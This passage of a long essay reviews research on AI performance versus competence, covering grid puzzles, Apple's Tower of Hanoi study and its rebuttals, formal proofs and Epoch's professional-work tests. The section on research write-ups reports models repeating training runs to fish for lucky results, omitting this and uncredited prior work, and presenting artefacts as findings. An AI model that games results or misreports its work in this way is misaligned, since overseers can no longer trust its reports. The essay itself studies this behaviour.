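| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 67 | 72 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 74 | 84 | 77 | 84 | 85 | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 57 | 42 | 65 | 69 | 77 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 86 | 39 |

Defining a concept was the easy part of the Potemkin study, but here it was the hardest or second-hardest of the five new tasks for every model. One reason is that the program had to work on about 300 grids. Another is probably that models can learn the definition of a haiku from their training text, whereas a puzzle's rule has no published definition.

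Here too, models were more often able to use an unfamiliar rule when they could state it, although stating it did not guarantee that they could use it. The counts in the study imply that the models made up a valid new pair 84% of the time when their program had worked on the puzzle's own grids, and 54% of the time when it had not. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote, the figures were 60% and 33%. Part of the difference arises because some puzzles are easier and some models stronger.

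Beger and colleagues emphasise that when a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the figure was bound to be low. How often a wrong answer came with a correct program is more informative. This happened 7% of the time for classifying and 16% for generating.

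The scores in the last column are low partly because a model has to pass all five tasks on the same puzzle. Ordinary unreliability also lowers them considerably. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without any change of task.

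The models mostly ran with little reasoning effort. More would probably have helped, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on only 22% of the puzzles when it could not think first. But no model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles.

### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, found a different mismatch, in which a model gives the right answer but states a rule other than the one the puzzle's designers intended. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 480 simpler puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked them to state the rule in words and produce the final grid.

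In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each colour as an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9, and Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours and take the one with the second-smallest digit. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it ignores where the colours are in the row and could fail if they were numbered differently.

With Python available, o3 got 363 of the 480 grids (75.6%) right, slightly more than the 73% that people had managed in an earlier experiment. The researchers then sorted its rules by hand. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

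| Rule that o3 stated | Right grids | Wrong grids | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Does not fit the examples | 23 | 42 | 35% |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 | 0% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. For people the figure was 9%, excluding the roughly one-fifth of their rules that were too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can overestimate a model's competence.

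The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because they saw pictures, in which colours have no numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people who had to work from digits might take the same shortcuts. But the unintended rules were still a weakness, since they led to the wrong grid 45% of the time. The table also supports paying attention to explanations, because o3's answer was almost certainly right when it stated the intended rule, but right only slightly more than half the time when it stated any other rule.

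The stated rules matched o3's grids in 98% of the cases that the researchers could judge, but the study does not establish that the rules produced the grids. A model could find a grid another way and then describe it.

When the models received pictures instead of digits, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. Only 29% of o3's grids were right, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so when a model stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, it seems more likely that it misread the picture than that it misunderstood the rule. By the definition in the Potemkin study, however, a model that states a rule correctly and then misapplies it does not understand the rule.

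### Ten grids for every rule

One correct grid is weak evidence that a model has the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It got 63% of all grids right. If those successes had been spread randomly, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles, so it apparently could apply some rules reliably and others only occasionally.

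Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of the rules inside the model by comparing its internal activity after it had read the examples for different puzzles. In the layer where the effect was strongest, 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, showed more similar activity for two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two with different operations. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles whose grids looked similar, so the model seems to represent something more abstract than the grids' appearance. They have not yet altered this activity to see whether the answers change, as others did with the Othello board, so it is not clear that the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

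## Puzzles, proofs and professional work: uneven performance across tasks

The best models of 2026 are uneven on a larger scale than small models solving grid puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the same model met only 65% of the requirements when given some of the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

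Such a gap could mean that the model is competent at mathematics but not at office work, that something held it back in the office work, or that its success in mathematics shows less than it seems to. Researchers have argued about gaps like this since June 2025, when a team at Apple published an experiment with four puzzles.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust and whose solutions models were unlikely to have memorised. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests partly because models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, while people did better on the 2025 one. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data.

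The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

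A simulator replayed every move. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a thinking phase, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, models that did not reason first matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but models began to fail at eight disks.

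The traces also changed with difficulty. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions before it found the right one. Close to the point of collapse, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was most pronounced in o3-mini.

Two further results seemed especially damaging. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Claude could also make around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk tower but only about four in River Crossing, where it failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.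 They conclude that reasoning models may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but concede that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

### Long answers and impossible crossings

The first reply to become well known was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its human co-author, Alex Lawsen, later said he had meant it as a joke, but it raised two serious objections.

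One objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and nobody can get six or more pairs across in a boat that size. The models therefore scored zero on those puzzles. This objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to the puzzle with three pairs, which Claude also failed.

The other objection is that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer, because the models had to list every move. The table shows how long the answers get, assuming about ten tokens per move. It also shows how often a model would list every move correctly if it made a mistake on one move in a thousand, a rate invented for illustration.

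| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens cannot explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. It might explain them with twelve, since a model that writes out the moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. Occasional errors explain more of the failures, because they can bring accuracy on the whole puzzle close to zero even if the model is equally accurate on every move.

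But if Claude made mistakes at a steady rate, the first would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Instead, Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. A steady error rate also doesn't explain why the traces got shorter. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* treats the shortening as a sign that models have some awareness of their own limits. If a model stops early because it predicts it will run out of room, its failure doesn't show whether it could have solved the puzzle.

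In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the need for one very long answer, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models got more than 100 pairs across. These large versions take little thought, though. Any solvable version with more than five pairs has a boat for at least four people, so one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. That solution is very long but simple, whereas the 11-move puzzle with three pairs requires a search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as the reply to Apple had pointed out.

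In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues gave a small model the strategy and current position for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and asked only for the next move. They repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, then passed the new position to a fresh copy of the model. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This shows that the model could apply the strategy to almost any position when it had nothing else to keep track of. However, the researchers supplied the strategy, and their software divided up the work and counted the votes, so the competence to solve the whole puzzle belonged to the system, not the model alone.

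Giving models tools had a similar effect. One model that had declared a puzzle impossible when it could only write text solved it once it could run code, and then solved much larger versions. For the Tower of Hanoi, at least, a model could have recalled a known program instead of working out a solution, because many textbooks include one.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the maze study, told the same magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", the limit on how many steps training has taught a model to follow. In his view, newer models have extended this limit, mostly without learning the algorithms.

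On all these accounts, newer models solve larger puzzles, but the accounts differ on what happens at still larger sizes. If a model has learned the algorithm, it should fail on very large puzzles only because it makes slips or runs out of room, and it should recover when it can work in stages. If it only has a longer horizon, it should collapse again at some larger size even when working in stages, much as small models trained on arithmetic became less reliable on longer problems. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results, and testing whether newer models can solve very large puzzles in stages would be a good way to do it.

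### Olympiad proofs in 2025

A simulator can check a list of moves, but for a long time only people could check the kind of proof mathematicians write. In early 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' answers to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Their paper, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model earned less than 5%.

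The same models did well at competitions that require only a numerical answer. In their proofs, they relied on unproven claims, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. Yet they almost always declared the problem solved. When two models graded the proofs, they awarded up to 20 times as many points as the experts had. The invalid proofs were apparently coherent enough for another model to give them credit.

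Progress was very fast after that. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

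determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

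Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a program that checks proofs. An author writes the theorem, definitions and proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a few fixed rules. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, so good prose or a phrase such as "careful examination shows" cannot replace a valid step.

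This makes a checked proof different from any other reasoning a model writes. A proof only has to be valid. If every step follows, the theorem is true whether the model found the proof by insight, by recombining old arguments or by trying thousands of things at random. An invalid proof has almost no chance of passing the kernel, but the models that graded the Olympiad answers were very likely to rate one highly.

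People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they intend. If someone had defined the permanent with the determinant's minus signs, Lean could have accepted a valid proof about the wrong quantity. But reading a few definitions is much easier than checking a long proof.

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems, and not only in fields where someone can verify the results. A checked proof shows why a theorem is true, but not why the model wrote that proof. Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought for the unit distance problem, but the company actually released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outsiders therefore can't study how the model reasoned, though this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

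A checked proof of an open problem is also better evidence of competence than an examination result, because no worked solution existed for the model to memorise. It is still evidence from one problem, and developers are more likely to announce their models' successes than their failures. The success may also depend partly on the checker. If one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a certain kind of theorem is valid, and a perfect checker rejects the failures, the model has a 99% chance of producing a valid proof within about 4,600 attempts. The system as a whole is then very reliable, although any single attempt is almost certainly invalid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a system of this general type, since it relies on Lean to check proofs. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem without Lean, according to Bubeck, so its success depends less on such filtering.

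### Office work at Epoch

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch therefore has people grade models' work on each task against a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix every mistake, and the requirements the model meets may be the easy ones.

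In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Critics accused Apple of the same mistake. A reader of the write-up could easily have missed the error, because "the models failed 22% of the time" is a coherent result.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed too much into its own design. But it made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

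Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a later round of tests. The two models are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model whether its report was good would not have revealed these weaknesses.

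Other tests rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 on a version of Epoch's index limited to mathematics, but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

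Paid freelance work is harder still. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model's work on a real project is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. The rate is rising quickly, but it started much lower than the mathematics scores would suggest.

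### Write-ups that claimed too much

Epoch has also tested whether models can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to invent a better way to train language models. The researchers compared the models' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen SDPO, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

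Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count. That figure drops to 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding improvements that violated the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups suggested otherwise. When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both described their methods in detail but hardly acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but that they omitted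 that the methods were unhelpful, old or both.

The models' working notes revealed more than their finished reports. Both models had recognised that repeating runs would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This fits the finding that models acknowledge hints far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers.

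Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing SDPO, but did not mention SDPO in its account. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after some poor results. Even when they knew the method, the models had trouble carrying it out, like the stock-management models that named the problem and then ordered badly.

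### Three explanations for uneven performance

There are three common explanations for why a model does so well at one task and so badly at another, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the model should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| It has no general competence and imitates familiar solutions | On tasks unlike its training data, even easy ones | More examples of the same kind |
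| It has many local competences, mostly where training could check its answers | On tasks whose results are hard to check | Training with good feedback on those tasks |
| It is competent, but limits on performance hide this | Wherever the format, the budget or a missing tool gets in the way | Removing the obstacle, without more training |

Kambhampati's view is close to the explanation in the top row. He thinks models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. Apple's River Crossing result fits this view well, because the model failed on a short puzzle that was probably rare in its training data and did much better on a long one that was common. His view does not fit well with proofs of problems that had been open for decades. Even if the model combined familiar steps, mathematicians do that too. And if retrieval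 can produce the proof that VP ≠ VNP, we learn little about what a model cannot do by calling its method retrieval.

Local competences best explain the pattern in professional work. Models are strongest at mathematics and code, where a program can check the result and training can reward it, and weaker at graphic design and research judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that evaluations of AI research have mostly found progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them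 harder to describe. One would expect this if training had removed the errors that a program can detect.

This explanation does not account for everything, because the models did badly at improving the score on a research training method, even though that score is easy to check. They may have lacked practice at projects that run for thousands of hours, where feedback comes late and it is hard to know which decision to credit.

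Some of the puzzle failures are best explained by competence that the test format hid. Breaking the 20-disk tower into single moves produced perfect performance without more training. Similarly, some models recognised a wrong image when asked to classify it first, but seldom mentioned the problem otherwise. At Epoch, by contrast, the models could use tools, and in the research test they had thousands of dollars' worth of computing and sometimes even the answer. Most of the failures in those two tests must have had a cause other than a restrictive format.

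### Fair comparisons with people

A comparison between a model and people has to account for the limits of both. The psychologist Chaz Firestone made this point about machine vision in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Changes to a picture's pixels that are too small for people to notice can make a vision system misclassify it. This may show that the machine sees differently from people, but it may also reflect the limited sharpness of human eyes.

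Firestone recommends three remedies. Researchers can put human limits on machines, for example by blurring the pictures before the machine processes them. They can put machine limits on people, for example by making them choose from the machine's fixed list of labels. In one such experiment, people guessed how a machine had labeled images that seemed meaningless, and they did better than chance. Where neither is possible, researchers can give each side a version of the task that suits it.

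Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles. A fair human version of the eight-disk tower would require someone to write down all 255 moves without seeing any disks, and a single mistake would count as failure. Many people who understand the puzzle would fail. But given paper and enough time, they would probably get three pairs across a river in 11 moves, so Claude's failure on that puzzle can't be excused on the grounds that people would fail too.

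The benchmark in Epoch's research test is a method the researchers picked after it had worked well enough to publish. Many capable people were working on similar methods at the time and did not discover it. A competent researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched it either, so the 15% figure is weak evidence that the models are worse than a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups are stronger evidence of a shortcoming, because no limit on time or computing forced the models to leave out the repeated runs.

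### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores suggest that a language model's abilities are related, even though its performance varies between tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared many models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, so a model that was good at one thing was usually good at the rest. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch did a similar analysis of newer models and tests and found a general dimension that explained about half of the variation. The next dimension, which he called "Claudiness", distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

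If a model's mathematics score helps to predict its score on law questions, the two must have something in common, which is a problem for the view that each success is an isolated trick. But the common factor need not be a general ability to reason. Larger models train on more material in every field, so they could also store more solutions or learn more narrow skills in each. Similarly, rich schools tend to do better than poor ones in both physics and football, though the two require different skills.

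A strong correlation across all models is also compatible with large gaps between the best ones. Suppose that every score is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill for that test, and that the separate skills have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two tests is then

variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of separate skill)

Across a wide range of old and new models, the standard deviation of general ability might be 10 points, which gives a correlation of 100/125 = 0.8. Among the few leading models it might be only 2 points, which lowers the correlation to 4/29 = 0.14. A general index is therefore little help in choosing between leading models, and it is unsurprising that two with the same index score can differ by 17 points on professional work.

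A better test of whether models have general competence is to train one in a single field and see how its performance changes in others. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), training versions of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics. Versions rewarded for correct answers also improved at other kinds of task, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. So at least some of what models learn from checked answers applies outside the field where they learned it. In a broader comparison, though, most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not improve similarly elsewhere.

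The evidence therefore suggests that models have some general ability that applies across tasks, and a great deal of task-specific skill where training could provide good feedback. Limits on performance hide part of both kinds of ability.

### When a failure or a success counts

An experimenter has to rule out limits on performance before counting a failure against a model's competence. This means giving the model more room, a better format or a suitable tool and seeing whether it recovers. She also has to rule out shortcuts before counting a success in favour of competence, by changing the problem so that memory, guessing or a giveaway in the question would no longer be enough.

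Neither condition should be used to explain away every result. A defender can always imagine another hidden limit, and a sceptic another hidden shortcut, so each should have to name the one they propose and say what would happen without it.

Failure on the six-pair River Crossing puzzle is not evidence about a model's ability, because the puzzle has no solution. Claude's failure with three pairs does count against it, since that puzzle had a short solution and the model had plenty of room to find it. A program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of planning, because the model could have recalled the program. GPT-6 Astra's score in the research test is weak evidence that it can invent training methods, because the method it was supposed to match was not new to it. The proof that VP ≠ VNP could not have been recalled from memory, and it could not have passed Lean's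 check just by sounding plausible.
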